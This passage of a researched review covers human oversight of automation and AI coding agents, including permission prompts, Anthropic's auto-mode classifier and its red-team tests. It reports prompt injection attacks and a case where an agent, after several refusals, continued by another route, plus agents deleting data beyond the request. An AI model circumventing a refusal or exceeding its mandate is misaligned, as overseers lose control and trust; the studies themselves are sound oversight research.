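| Observers' rating of teamwork, from 1 to 5 | 2.2 | 2.3 | 3.2 |

Teams with the synthetic pilot did about as well overall as teams of novices, and the 44-point difference was not statistically significant. But the synthetic pilot flew worse than novices, and its teams took longer on each target. Their scores also fell between the first mission and the last, while teams with the trained experimenter improved over the first four missions. Novices with a few hours' practice are a low standard for comparison, and the experimenter's teams easily beat both other groups.

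Before the experiment, the synthetic pilot scored 889 in 120 test runs with simple computer programs as its partners, better than the average human. With people as its partners, it scored 608. This illustrates the joint-system argument, because its high score in testing did not predict how it would do in a team. Part of the drop may have occurred because the synthetic pilot stopped responding altogether in four missions, for which the researchers had to estimate the team scores statistically. Its own scores also varied about three times as much as the novices' did, which suggests that some missions went very badly while others went well.

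Cooke and colleagues think the main weakness was how information moved around the team. They distinguish pushing information (sending it before anyone asks) from pulling it (asking for it). Members of a good team learn what the others need and push more as they gain experience. Teams with the synthetic pilot sent about 15 status updates, compared with 19 in the novice teams and 26 in the experimenter's teams, and had to repeat requests more often.

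Cooke and colleagues summarise this as more pulling than pushing, but their counts support only part of that description. In the first mission, teams with the synthetic pilot made fewer enquiries about their teammates' status, about 6 compared with 14 and 18 in the other two groups. The clearer difference is that enquiries fell with experience in the other groups but stayed the same in these teams. Teams with the synthetic pilot both pulled and pushed less information, and they did not get better at exchanging it.

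Teams were also supposed to adapt to unexpected events, such as the arrival of a new target. The odds of handling such an event successfully were about four times higher in the experimenter's teams than in the novice teams, and about seven times higher than in the teams with the synthetic pilot. The difference between the novice and synthetic-pilot teams could have been due to chance.

Passing on information at the right time probably explains much of the experimenter's success, but the experiment doesn't prove it, because the experimenter also knew the task far better than a novice and no group had an expert pilot who ignored the script. Cooke and colleagues suggest giving a synthetic teammate the same habits and using it to train people. That seems reasonable, because the script was fairly simple and the human members of those teams performed well with only a few hours' experience.

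### Believing that a teammate is a machine

In an earlier experiment with 20 teams, every pilot was a person. The researchers told the navigator and photographer in half the teams that the pilot was a computer, and in the other half that it was a person somewhere else. Any difference between the groups would come from what these two believed about the pilot.

Teams that thought the pilot was a computer sent slightly more messages than the other teams, and the two groups had nearly identical team scores of 256 and 259. These full results do not support the first impression Cooke and Myers (2013) reported in *Issues Relevant for Synthetic Teammate*, that people ignored the supposed computer and wrote to it tersely. People also gave the supposed computer more suggestions, 696 in total compared with 511, which Cooke and colleagues interpreted as a need for control, but the average difference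 was not statistically significant.

People rated the pilot more highly when they believed it was a computer, and were keener to work with it again. They may have been impressed that a computer could do the job at all. When the researchers asked afterwards whether they had ever suspected the pilot was human, 90% said yes. The question itself may have suggested the idea, but their answers leave some doubt about how many people were deceived.

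### Patient and interrupting assistants

People's opinions of a machine can also depend on how politely it behaves. Christopher Miller complained in 2000 that adaptive interfaces too often behaved like small children, interrupting people to show off what they could do. In 2004 Raja Parasuraman and Miller tested whether such behavior affected performance. Sixteen people, some of them pilots, diagnosed engine faults in a flight simulator with the help of an automated assistant. Its advice was right either 60% or 80% of the time, and it either waited for the person or interrupted and pressed for the next step.

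People trusted the patient assistant more than the one that interrupted, and they diagnosed faults better with it. They performed almost as well with a patient assistant that was 60% reliable as with an interrupting one that was 80% reliable.

The improvement in diagnosis is easy to explain, since interruptions make it harder to think. The effect on trust is more worrying. People trusted the patient version of the assistant more, even though the researchers had fixed how often it was right and its patience was therefore no reason to believe it.

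A larger experiment found less benefit from politeness. Guyton (2021), in *The Impact of Automation Etiquette on User Performance and Trust*, asked 208 students to do a simulated task, either dispatching taxis or choosing battlefield targets, with an aid that gave polite or rude feedback. Rudeness raised perceived workload in some conditions, but people performed better with the rude aid in others. Guyton suggests that the rude messages may have caught their attention. Politeness raised some ratings of trust, but one of these measured people's confidence that they could succeed without the aid, not their trust in it. Another measured how much they relied on the aid, and politeness affected that rating only when the aid recommended decisions.

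Whether extra trust does harm depends on how good the machine is. Suppose that a person working alone is right 75% of the time and accepts an assistant's advice without checking in some share of cases:

| Share of advice accepted unchecked | Overall accuracy if the assistant is right 60% of the time | Overall accuracy if the assistant is right 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 69% | 77% |
| 80% | 63% | 79% |

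If politeness doubled how often people accepted an assistant's advice, it would help slightly with the better assistant and do more harm with the worse one. A designer can safely remove needless interruptions, but making an assistant sound friendly or confident can lead people to accept wrong advice as well as right advice.

### Tools or teammates?

In a 2022 report on research needs for the Air Force, a US National Academies committee chaired by Mica Endsley made the case for teaming people with AI. The committee expected AI to remain imperfect in complicated situations, so people and machines would have to watch for each other's mistakes and adjust to each other's actions. It wanted research on how they could share situation awareness, communicate and train together. It thought people should stay in charge of the machines rather than work with them as equals, for both ethical and practical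 reasons.

*Beyond Cooperative Robotics*, by Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, proposes designing robots around interdependence so that they function less like tools and more like teammates. On this view, a robot that can do more by itself may still be a poor teammate if nobody can see what it is doing or help it when it gets stuck.

Shneiderman accepts that people need to understand and control their machines but thinks the teammate metaphor makes this harder. A designer trying to build a teammate may copy human conversation and neglect what machines do differently, such as searching millions of records or displaying a thousand measurements at once. The word can also blur responsibility, because a program can't answer for a mistake as a human teammate can, and prosecutors could not charge the software after the Tempe crash as they could the operator.

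He also rejects the assumption that more automation must mean less human control. A digital camera sets the focus and exposure automatically, but the photographer chooses the picture and can override the settings. The camera doesn't have to be considered a colleague to be both highly automated and fully under its owner's control.

The two sides are closer on design than they sound. Shneiderman wants machines whose actions people can see, predict and reverse, and Klein and colleagues asked for much the same from a team player. They differ mainly over initiative and appearance. Advocates of teaming want a machine to volunteer information, keep track of what its partners are trying to do and sometimes question a goal. Shneiderman worries that if a machine is built to seem like a partner, people will assume it understands more than it does.

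Language models have made the question more pressing, because they can hold an ordinary conversation without the templates that the synthetic pilot needed. Developers already work with conversational coding agents every day. *Will human-autonomy teaming (HAT) mean that AI will be viewed more as...* uses simulated conversations to examine what makes people see a conversational AI as a teammate. People's perceptions don't settle the dispute, though, because Shneiderman warns about people mistaking a tool for a teammate.

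Two large experiments published in 2025 measured the work people produced. For *The Cybernetic Teammate*, Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues had 776 professionals at Procter & Gamble develop ideas for new products, alone or in pairs, with or without AI. Compared with the solutions of people working alone without AI, those of pairs without AI were 0.24 standard deviations better, and those of individuals with AI were 0.37 better. Pairs with AI did only slightly better than individuals with AI, at 0.39.

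An individual with AI thus did at least as well as a pair of people, which is impressive. But the AI was a chatbot that answered when someone typed a question, so Shneiderman could fairly call it a very good tool.

Harang Ju and Sinan Aral built an AI agent that was closer to a teammate because it could send messages and edit the shared work. They assigned more than 2,300 people to make advertisements with either the agent or another person. People paired with the agent produced about 60% more per person, although much of this difference comes from counting one worker in the pair instead of two. Their advertisements had better text but worse images, and did about as well overall with real audiences as those made by two people.

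In a 2024 review, Jan Schmutz and colleagues reported that adding an AI teammate often reduced coordination, communication and trust. Many of the studies they reviewed used older, simpler agents, so language models may do better. But fluent conversation solves only one of the synthetic pilot's problems. An agent also has to recognise what a busy colleague needs to know and send it before being asked, without sending so much that the colleague stops reading.

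None of these experiments compares a teammate with a tool of equal ability. Most compare a machine with a person or with no help. To decide between the two sides, researchers could give each trained team one of four versions of the same AI model. Two versions would track the team's goals and offer information without being asked, and the other two would respond only to requests. Within each pair, one would have a name and converse like a colleague, and the other would show the same content on a plain display. Each team would work with its version for weeks and at some point receive plausible but wrong information from it.

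If the versions that volunteer information improved the team's results whether or not they seemed human, designers should copy the behaviour of good teammates and leave out the personality. The existing experiments weakly support this. The trained pilot's way of exchanging information was associated with much better teamwork, while believing the pilot was a machine changed people's opinions but not their scores. Advocates of teaming would have the better case if people coordinated better with the conversational version and still caught its mistakes. If people liked it more and accepted more of its wrong information, Shneiderman would be right.

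## Software developers supervising coding agents

The synthetic pilot worked only in a laboratory, but many software developers now supervise AI agents in their jobs. A developer describes a task, such as fixing a bug, in plain language, and the agent reads the relevant files, edits the code, runs commands and tests the result. Anthropic found that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, spend an average of 20 hours a week with it.

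A command can delete data, install a program or send files to another computer, and its effects may never appear in the finished code. Agents therefore ask for permission before many actions, typically by showing the developer the command and waiting for them to approve or reject it. To answer well, the developer must work out what the command would do, whether it serves the task and whether anyone could undo it.

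Approval prompts often give developers little help in judging what they are being asked to allow. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a study of 290 reports of agents damaging files, describes a request to run a setup script. The request looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code the script contains. Uninformative prompts played a part in 31 of the reports and automatic approval in 80, with a few involving both. Some users had switched on a "YOLO mode" that allows every action without asking.

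Airlines train and test pilots before they supervise an autopilot, but a developer needs only to install a coding agent to become its supervisor. The developer is also the user who wants the job finished, and when the agent asks them a question, it does nothing until they answer.

### One dangerous command

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a large experiment on permission prompts. The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran. Anthropic also gave the same commands to an automatic classifier, an AI model that allows or blocks each action.

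| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected it | 137 | 6 | 143 (13.6%) |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 (89%) | 116 | 1,053 |

If either the testers or the classifier could block a command, the two together would have caught 943, or 89.6%, just over half a percentage point more than the classifier alone. If their mistakes had been independent, the testers would have caught about 16 of the 116 commands that the classifier allowed. They caught six, which suggests that the commands the classifier missed were also harder for people to catch.

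Testers rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session, but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate stayed the same. Developers use the term "approval fatigue" when people stop paying close attention after approving many harmless requests. It resembles the vigilance decrement, but fatigue can't be the main reason for the testers' poor result, because they missed about 83% even early on. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the 17% and the 5% come from different people. Those who got through 50 prompts may have been quick to approve from the start.

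Each tester met a single danger without warning, so all 1,053 results are responses to a first failure. Most automation experiments lack this strength.

The result probably overstates how much developers miss in their own work, though. The testers worked in an environment built for the study, where they had nothing of their own to lose and knew less about which commands belonged. Anthropic also sells the product, and published the figures when it announced that the classifier would become the default. A high catch rate isn't enough by itself, since a classifier that blocked everything would catch 100% of dangerous commands. But *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an earlier test on 10,000 ordinary actions, in which the classifier wrongly blocked only 0.4%. None of these limits seems large enough to explain the whole gap between 13.6% and 89%.

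People can do much better than 13.6% when they have few requests to judge and no other task. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without software backgrounds supervised an agent through a simulated day of errands. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. Some participants decided whether to approve each action, some left the decisions to an AI reviewer, and the rest set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information.

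Yan's figures imply that people who approved each action blocked about 60% of the overreach and the AI reviewer blocked about 54%, a gap that could easily be chance. People with standing rules blocked only about 40%. They could set each rule to "allow", "ask" or "never", and they chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. When the agent asked, they usually said yes, and they had personally approved 133 of the 148 unwanted actions that went through in this group.

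### Prompts and plans

Claude Code can also present a plan before it starts work. According to Anthropic, users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of plans.

Developers approved 97% of prompts but rejected 39% of plans, which shows that they have opinions about plans and act on them. The high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, because most commands are harmless and a perfectly careful person would approve nearly all of them. Many of the rejections probably mean only that the developer wanted a different approach, so the rejection rate doesn't show that people are good at catching dangerous plans.

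One reason may be that a plan is easier to judge. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) compares the ways agents ask for approval and finds that people get the most information from plans and from displays of the exact changes to a file. Most approval prompts in current products show a single line of raw command, which gives far less information.

Developers also seem to care most about problems that a plan can reveal. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers about why they stepped in while an agent was working. Of these, 65% said the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading the wrong way, 51% said it had changed more than they asked, and only 34% said it was about to run a risky command.

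This suggests having people judge what the agent is trying to do and leaving most individual commands to an automatic check. But approving a plan doesn't settle every later decision. In one case from Anthropic's internal records, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", meaning old lines of development. The agent deleted the copies on the shared server, though the user may have meant only those on their own machine.

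The classifier is weakest in cases like this. It missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone too far, though with so few cases the true rate could be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. The user knows what they meant, so asking them is worth the interruption when an action is hard to undo and neither the request nor the plan clearly covers it.

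### How developers oversee agents

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers and found four kinds of oversight work:

- **Setting limits beforehand**, for example by listing things the agent must never delete.
- **Planning with the agent**, which includes breaking the job into small pieces and sometimes writing the crucial lines of code as a guide.
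- **Monitoring the agent as it works**, and stopping it if it goes wrong.
- **Reviewing the result** and asking for corrections.

The developers rarely monitored agents in real time. They gave the agents small tasks that finished quickly and relied on checking the results. Checking was hard work too, because they hadn't written the code and because each correction could change other parts of it, so they had to review it all again. One developer still did this in full, saying "I read every single line. I approve every single line," while others took shortcuts.

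Some developers read the plan and assumed that the agent had followed it. Some accepted code because it passed its tests, which is reasonable if the tests are good, but the agent had often written the tests too. Some skimmed the changes or the agent's summary of them. Developers tended to trust the agent when they knew little about a programming language or library, although that was when they were least able to spot a mistake. One developer, who had not known Go a month earlier, had shipped a feature in it and said, "I'm not a judge of Go, but it works."

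One developer gave the same task to two agents and felt more confident when they agreed. Checking one agent against another is useful only if they make different mistakes, and agents built on similar models may well make the same ones.

Nobody can read everything an agent produces and still save time by using it, so Dhanorkar and colleagues don't regard these shortcuts as laziness. They interviewed 17 people in the summer of 2025, 12 of whom worked at Microsoft, as the researchers did. People who now leave agents running for hours may supervise them differently.

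Usage data suggest that supervision changes with experience. Anthropic's February 2026 study of millions of interactions, *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy in Practice*, found that new users let the agent run without any prompts in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. That is nearly double the rate, but the absolute increase is small, and The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes it as not much more intervention.

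The most likely explanation is that experienced users stop approving each step and instead watch for signs of trouble. Part of the increase in interruptions may also come directly from turning off approval prompts, since interrupting is then the only way to stop the agent. The figures don't show whether these users interrupt at the right moments.

Two studies from the autumn of 2026 asked developers how they decide on permissions. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 practitioners and surveyed 115 more for *Let the Agent Do It?*. Of the 107 who answered the questions on permissions, 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% that they skimmed them and 21% that they approved by default. Most said they paid closer attention when the agent wanted to write, delete or gain extra privileges (77%), or when a request was unexpected (64%). This is a sensible way to prioritise, similar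 to how the Swedish emergency staff answered severe alarms first. But a third said they had become less careful over time, and one interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

Wu and colleagues found that developers who reviewed an agent's code carefully were not clearly more careful about approving its actions. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without looking closely, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. Knowing the risks didn't seem to help either. Of the developers who had heard of security or privacy problems with agents, 70% often approved actions without close review, compared with 43% of those who had not. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how much people used agents.

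These figures are self-reported, and approving a familiar, harmless action at a glance is not a mistake. But people rarely exaggerate their own carelessness, so the true figures may be worse.

The same habits cause trouble for agents that learn when to ask. Shukla, Feng and colleagues (*Hedwig*, 2026) surveyed 21 engineers, 11 of whom wanted the agent to check in at key milestones, and then built an agent that adjusts how often it asks based on the developer's earlier decisions. In a small test with an invented cautious developer, it asked about all four changes that needed approval and two that didn't, while Claude Code with written instructions asked about only two of the four. But Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approval may reflect tiredness or a deadline instead of a preference. An agent that learns from a tired developer's approvals would ask less often when the developer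 had stopped checking.

### Twice the output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) found no sudden fall in software quality at a company whose technology chief had ordered a doubling of output with AI. Quality might be expected to fall as agents write more software if developers often approve work they haven't examined. The researchers followed 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The average number of changes each active developer submitted rose from 21.2 a month to 44.3, and the share of changes that reversed an earlier one declined slightly.

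Human review had become much thinner by then:

| Share of changes that received | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any review by a person | 89% | 68% |
| A review with a written comment from a person | 39% | 21% |
| An automatic review by AI | 19% | 84% |

Each reviewer was handling about twice as many changes, and most of the extra ones got approval without comment.

This is the best evidence here that less human checking need not cause obvious damage, at least when automatic checking replaces it. But a reversal happens only if somebody notices a problem and decides to undo the whole change. He and colleagues acknowledge that their measures miss defects, incidents and code that becomes harder to maintain. Bug fixes per developer also grew faster than changes overall, and they couldn't tell whether the fixes dealt with old defects or new ones. The study concerns finished code, so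 it provides little evidence about dangerous commands, such as one that deletes a database, which would not appear as a reversed change.

Developers in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) said that AI brought them more and larger changes to review and pressure to go faster, and that some reviews became shallow or did not happen. One company, StrongDM, instructs its agents that people must not review code.

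### Automatic approval as the default

On 14 August 2026 Anthropic began making its classifier, which it calls auto mode, the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans. In October it announced the same for most of its other apps. Large companies had to opt in at first.

Auto mode lets the agent read files and edit those in the project without a check, because developers can review and undo the edits. Other actions go to the classifier unless a narrower rule allows them. Its fast first stage blocks anything doubtful, and a slower second stage rechecks what the first one blocked. The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so persuasive ones can't affect its decisions.

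Dangerous actions are rare, so many blocks will be false alarms, as with hospital monitors. But here the agent responds to a false alarm by trying again, without interrupting the user. It turns to the user only if it can't find another way, and manual prompts return after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session.

An agent that looks for another way after a refusal also poses a risk. One person interviewed by Salerno and colleagues refused several of an agent's requests. The agent then stopped asking and carried on by a different route, and the interviewee couldn't tell whether it had respected the refusals.

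The main argument for the new default is that many users had already bypassed most permission checks. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, nearly half of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let almost any command through, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks off. For these people, the classifier adds protection. Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged, and found serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode, an AI model graded the harm, and the flagged sessions may not be typical of either group.

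In the blog post *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) agrees that constantly asking people to confirm actions doesn't keep them safe. But he notes that 11% of the dangerous commands still got through, and he worries most about prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or file that the agent reads. Trajectory Labs, which Anthropic hired to test this, attempted 720 attacks on agents in auto mode, and none succeeded. However, Anthropic's latest models resisted all but 0.09% of the attacks even with permission checks off, so the test shows little about what the classifier adds. Willison wants more independent confirmation. He describes a software package whose instructions tell the agent to download a second package that steals data, and doubts that any classifier could recognise such an attack.

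Apollo Research, an AI safety company, gave the classifier a harder test. The classifier missed 12% of the invented attacks at first, and 7% after Anthropic improved it. These attacks were deliberately more malicious than an agent's ordinary mistakes.

The case for automatic approval is strong for routine work, since few people were reading the prompts anyway, but much weaker for a developer who does read them. Anthropic said of an earlier version that switching is "arguably a regression" for someone who approves every action carefully, and it still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. To follow that advice, a developer who no longer sees most commands has to notice when a change is high-stakes.

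Willison would rather limit what the agent can reach, so that a mistake or an attack can do little damage. Many developers want something similar. When Wu and colleagues asked what would persuade them to give agents more freedom, 59% of the answers mentioned firm limits, a clear view of what the agent was doing or a way to undo its actions. Such limits work even when nobody is paying attention, but they take effort to maintain because each new tool needs its own settings. An agent without access to the network or to live data also can't do jobs that require them.

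## Where the older findings fit general-purpose AI assistants and where they fail

Software developers can often test an agent's work by running it. Someone who asks a general-purpose AI assistant to summarise a contract usually can't, and has probably never been trained to supervise a machine. Most findings about supervision come from people in very different jobs. Whether a finding carries over depends on whether its cause is still present.

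| Case | Machine's job | Who supervises | Time to recover | How the failure appears | Changes to the system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wartime radar | Fixed | Trained observers | Minutes | Hidden, since a missed blip leaves no trace | Rare |
| Three Mile Island | Fixed | Licensed operators | About two hours | Loud alarms, hidden leak | Rare |
| Hospital monitors | Fixed | Nurses | Seconds to minutes | Mostly false alarms | Rare |
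| Air France 447 | Fixed | Airline pilots | About a minute before the stall | Obvious disconnection, unexplained cause | Rare |
| Asiana 214 | Fixed | Airline pilots | Seconds | Hidden, since the autothrottle was still on | Rare |
| Uber's test car | Fixed | A paid test operator | Seconds | Hidden until just before impact | Still in development |
| Coding agents | Open-ended | Developers, with no required training | Seconds for a deletion, days for a bug | Obvious or hidden | Frequent |
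| AI writing assistants | Open-ended | Anyone | Usually hours or days | Mostly hidden | Frequent |

AI assistants differ from the older machines in almost every column of the table, but hidden failures appear throughout. The older lessons about hidden failures should therefore apply best to AI assistants, and lessons that depend on a fixed job or a few seconds' warning should apply least well.

### The case for transfer

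Simkute, Tankelevitch and colleagues (2024), in *Ironies of Generative AI*, give four reasons why AI tools can cost people time instead of saving it, and find precedents in older automation:

- People stop producing work and start evaluating it.
- The tool rearranges their work and adds new jobs, such as writing prompts and adapting the output.
- Its suggestions interrupt them.
- Easy tasks become easier and hard tasks become harder.

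Their evidence comes mostly from programmers. In a 2022 study by Vaithilingam and colleagues, people using Copilot, an early AI coding assistant, failed to finish their tasks more often than people using ordinary autocomplete, and were no faster when they did finish. Some said they had no intuition about where a bug might be in code they hadn't written. In another study, programmers who were given too many suggestions to read closely scanned them for familiar keywords.

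This is direct evidence about AI, but it concerns tools that completed code as people typed. Agents now run and test their own code, so they may save more time than those tools did. Simkute and colleagues also interpret the programmers' difficulties as a loss of situation awareness, but this is an analogy, because the programmers described feeling lost and nobody tested what they knew. They also equate the fourth reason with clumsy automation, but the two are not quite the same. Wiener's complaint was about timing, and a programmer with a hard bug can usually take a break, which a pilot can't do during a descent.

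Endsley's *Ironies of artificial intelligence* adds five problems to those Bainbridge identified. The first, that AI is still not very intelligent, is out of date. In 2023 Endsley could describe ChatGPT as only rephrasing information and predicting the next word, but that description is hard to reconcile with agents that write and test whole programs.

The other four do not depend on AI being weak. An update can make a user's mental model of the AI wrong without the user noticing. Capable AI can lower people's awareness of a situation, and people are poor at noticing this. Across 37 studies, people's ratings of their own awareness had little relation to their scores on awareness tests. AI can have biases that users cannot see, and users may start from its recommendation and look for evidence to support it. Finally, fluent language removes the cues people normally use to judge information,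 such as its source, its age and whether the data conflict.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that "oversight degrades the overseer." In their account, an agent produces more plans, actions and explanations than its user can follow. The user begins to approve them out of habit, does less of the underlying work and so becomes less able to judge it. They also describe a risk that older automation did not pose. Companies train AI models partly on people's approval, so careless approvals could teach later models to write confident summaries that are easy to skim.

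Some of these claims have much more evidence from AI than others:

| Claim | Evidence from AI | What rests on analogy or argument |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluating AI output takes up much of the time it saves | User studies of early coding assistants | That lost situation awareness is the cause |
| Updates make users' mental models wrong | Very little | Research on mental models of older automation |
| Fluent answers hide how reliable they are | ChatGPT produced false accounts on 80 of 100 misinformation topics | That readers believed them because they were fluent |
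| People approve agents' actions without examining them | Interviews with developers and their published complaints | That the cause is a shift to fast, automatic thinking |
| Using AI weakens the skills that oversight needs | The Polish colonoscopy study, and lower brain connectivity in people writing essays with AI | That supervising agents has the same effect |
| Careless approvals train agents to be harder to oversee | People prefer and trust models that flatter them | The feedback loop itself |

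The essay study is weak evidence of lost skill, because lower brain connectivity while people write with help doesn't show that they can no longer write alone.

The slogan also combines two processes that need different remedies. People who approve requests carelessly because they are tired may recover after a rest, but people who have lost a skill need practice. The evidence for careless approval is fairly good, but the evidence that experts lose their skills is much weaker.

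Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions for the user to authorise. The difference is real, but it doesn't rule out adaptation. Experienced users of Claude Code interrupt it more often than new users do, which may mean they have learned when to step in. Dhanorkar and colleagues point out that most research on overseeing AI consists of artificial checking tasks or conceptual arguments, so it is hard to say more.

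In *The Rise of the AI Co-Pilot*, Sellen and Horvitz (2023) argue that lessons from aviation apply only partly to AI. They take four warnings from aviation: people monitor machines poorly, trust them too much, struggle to take over from them and lose their own skills. Because AI systems are more general than an autopilot, change more and can produce plausible falsehoods, Sellen and Horvitz want to adapt the remedies, for example with tutorials that show users wrong answers as well as right ones. They also suggest that AI should sometimes monitor the person, as a spelling checker does. Fitts and his co-authors recommended something similar in 1951.

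The comparison of an AI assistant to a co-pilot has a weakness. An airline captain can fly the aircraft without the co-pilot, but people often ask an assistant to do things they can't do themselves.

### Where the comparison breaks down

A pilot can learn an autothrottle's modes from a manual. The crew of Asiana 214 misunderstood one of those modes, but an instructor could have explained it in a few sentences. Nobody can write a manual like that for a language model, because its answer depends on the wording of the request, the earlier conversation and the documents it has read. In one survey that Simkute and colleagues cite, programmers' main complaint about AI assistants was not knowing which part of their code the tool had relied on. Products built around a model do have modes, such as planning and acting, and people can still confuse those.

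AI assistants also have no agreed limit of competence. A carmaker can specify the roads and speeds at which a level 3 car may drive itself, but an assistant may answer a hard question and then fail at one that looks easier. One successful run is also weak evidence that the next will go well, because an assistant may not repeat its success. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026), agents did the same tasks twice with nothing going wrong, and both runs ended in the same state only 63% of the time.

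People using an AI assistant also choose their tasks as they go, whereas a plant's designers can analyse the operators' work and train them for it. A user might ask the assistant to translate a letter and then to estimate the load on a beam, without noticing that they can judge the first answer but not the second.

Slides from the National Academies divide automation failures into broken hardware, faulty software and automation that does not do what the person expects. Many of an assistant's mistakes are of the last kind. Nothing has visibly broken, and a false sentence reads as smoothly as a true one. Citations help only readers who open them. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which people took the mere presence of citations as a sign of accuracy.

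In one experiment, teaching people how the system works may have done harm, though it seems an obvious remedy. Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues (2026), in *From Use to Oversight*, asked 48 people with little experience of AI writing tools to write a cover letter with an AI assistant. The assistant offered up to five suggestions at a time, and the researchers put a grammar or spelling mistake into two of every five. Half the participants watched a four-minute video on how to use the assistant. The rest watched a nine-minute version that also explained how it generated suggestions.

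The second group understood the assistant better and found it easier to use, but their letters contained more errors, by about two-thirds of a standard deviation. They also accepted more flawed suggestions relative to the length of their letters. Rismani and colleagues think understanding the system may have made people trust it too much.

One reason for caution is that only 42% of the second group were native English speakers, compared with 67% of the first. The researchers found no sign that this explained the result, but a study of 48 people could easily miss such an effect. A pilot study with eight people had also pointed the other way. The longer video explained how suggestions arise but not when they are likely to be wrong, which is what a supervisor most needs to know. The study is a good reason to test explanations before relying on them, but it doesn't show that understanding the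 system is useless.

### Machines that repair their own mistakes

An AI agent that types into the wrong box may see the result and correct it, whereas the relief valve at Three Mile Island stayed open until someone closed the valve behind it. In *When to Intervene?*, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) examined 1,403 errors in 1,259 recorded runs. Without outside help, agents recovered from 54.8% of their errors in one set of computer tasks, such as editing documents and spreadsheets, and from 32.8% in a set of web tasks. Recovery typically took two or three steps, though one took 78.

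The rate in the first set ranged from 46% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 66% for the later Claude Sonnet 4.5. Both models are now old, and current ones may do better.

A user who stepped in at every error would often waste effort, because an AI agent can correct some errors itself. Waiting gives it time to do so, just as a short delay on a hospital alarm gives some problems time to resolve. But waiting is safe only if nothing irreversible happens in the meantime. An agent may notice that it has deleted the wrong folder, for example, and have no way to recover it.

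When agents recovered from every error in a run, they completed the task 60% of the time, compared with 18% when they recovered from only some errors and 21% when they recovered from none. Duan and colleagues trained a program to predict which errors would persist. It identified between 59% and 75% of them, depending on the model, so a user who relied on its warnings would miss the rest.

Agents are much better at noticing some failures than others. Kraishan gave six models 24 multi-step tasks and made one of their tools fail partway through. When the tool returned an error message, the agents treated it as a problem in 91.3% of trials. When it returned a plausible wrong value, such as a number off by 20% to 60%, they did so in only 58.8%. They also reported a problem in 26.8% of trials where the tool had worked, so some of these detections may have been right by chance.

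Telling two of the models to check every result made no clear difference in a further test. Models that reasoned at length before acting noticed fewer faults than their ordinary counterparts. These were older or smaller models, and Kraishan could count a fault as noticed only if the agent mentioned it, but the gap between the two kinds of failure is still large.

Self-repair may therefore change which errors reach people. Suppose an agent meets 100 faults that produce an error message and 100 that produce a plausible wrong value, and repairs every fault it notices. At Kraishan's rates, about 9 of the first kind and 41 of the second would remain, so the second kind would rise from half of the total to 82%. The user's leftover job, in Bainbridge's terms, would be to find the errors that the agent could not. There would be far fewer errors to find, but most would be the kind that people miss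 too, as many students did in the space-capsule experiment.

### Drafting a technical report

Suppose an engineer at a water company asks an assistant to find out why a group of pumps keeps failing. The assistant has five years of maintenance logs and the manufacturer's manuals. Ten minutes later it produces a 20-page report, with 120 factual claims and a recommendation to replace the seals.

**Allocation.** A designer using the Fitts list would have divided the job in advance, but the engineer divides it while working, asking first for a summary of the logs, then for failure rates and then for a cause. By the third request the assistant is making the diagnosis, though nobody decided that it should. It would be better to divide the work by what the engineer can check and how much harm a mistake would do. The assistant can count failures, because the engineer can check the count by recounting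 a sample. For the diagnosis, the engineer should write down the likely causes before reading the assistant's answer. Mitchell and colleagues recommend committing to a view first in this way, so that people don't anchor on the machine's output.

**Monitoring.** The engineer can read at any speed and take breaks, so the vigilance decrement hardly matters. But if the last ten reports had no errors, the engineer will expect none in this one. If three of the 120 claims are wrong and the engineer checks 30 at random, there is only a 58% chance of finding at least one error. Checking every claim that the recommendation depends on would be a better use of the same time.

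A better display may not make people more accurate at checking an AI agent's work. *AI and the ironies of automation*, an essay on AI agents, points out how much effort has gone into the displays, controls and alerts of industrial control stations. An engineer working with an AI agent has a chat window and a long document. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) tested an interface that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster and felt more confident, but they were not meaningfully more accurate.

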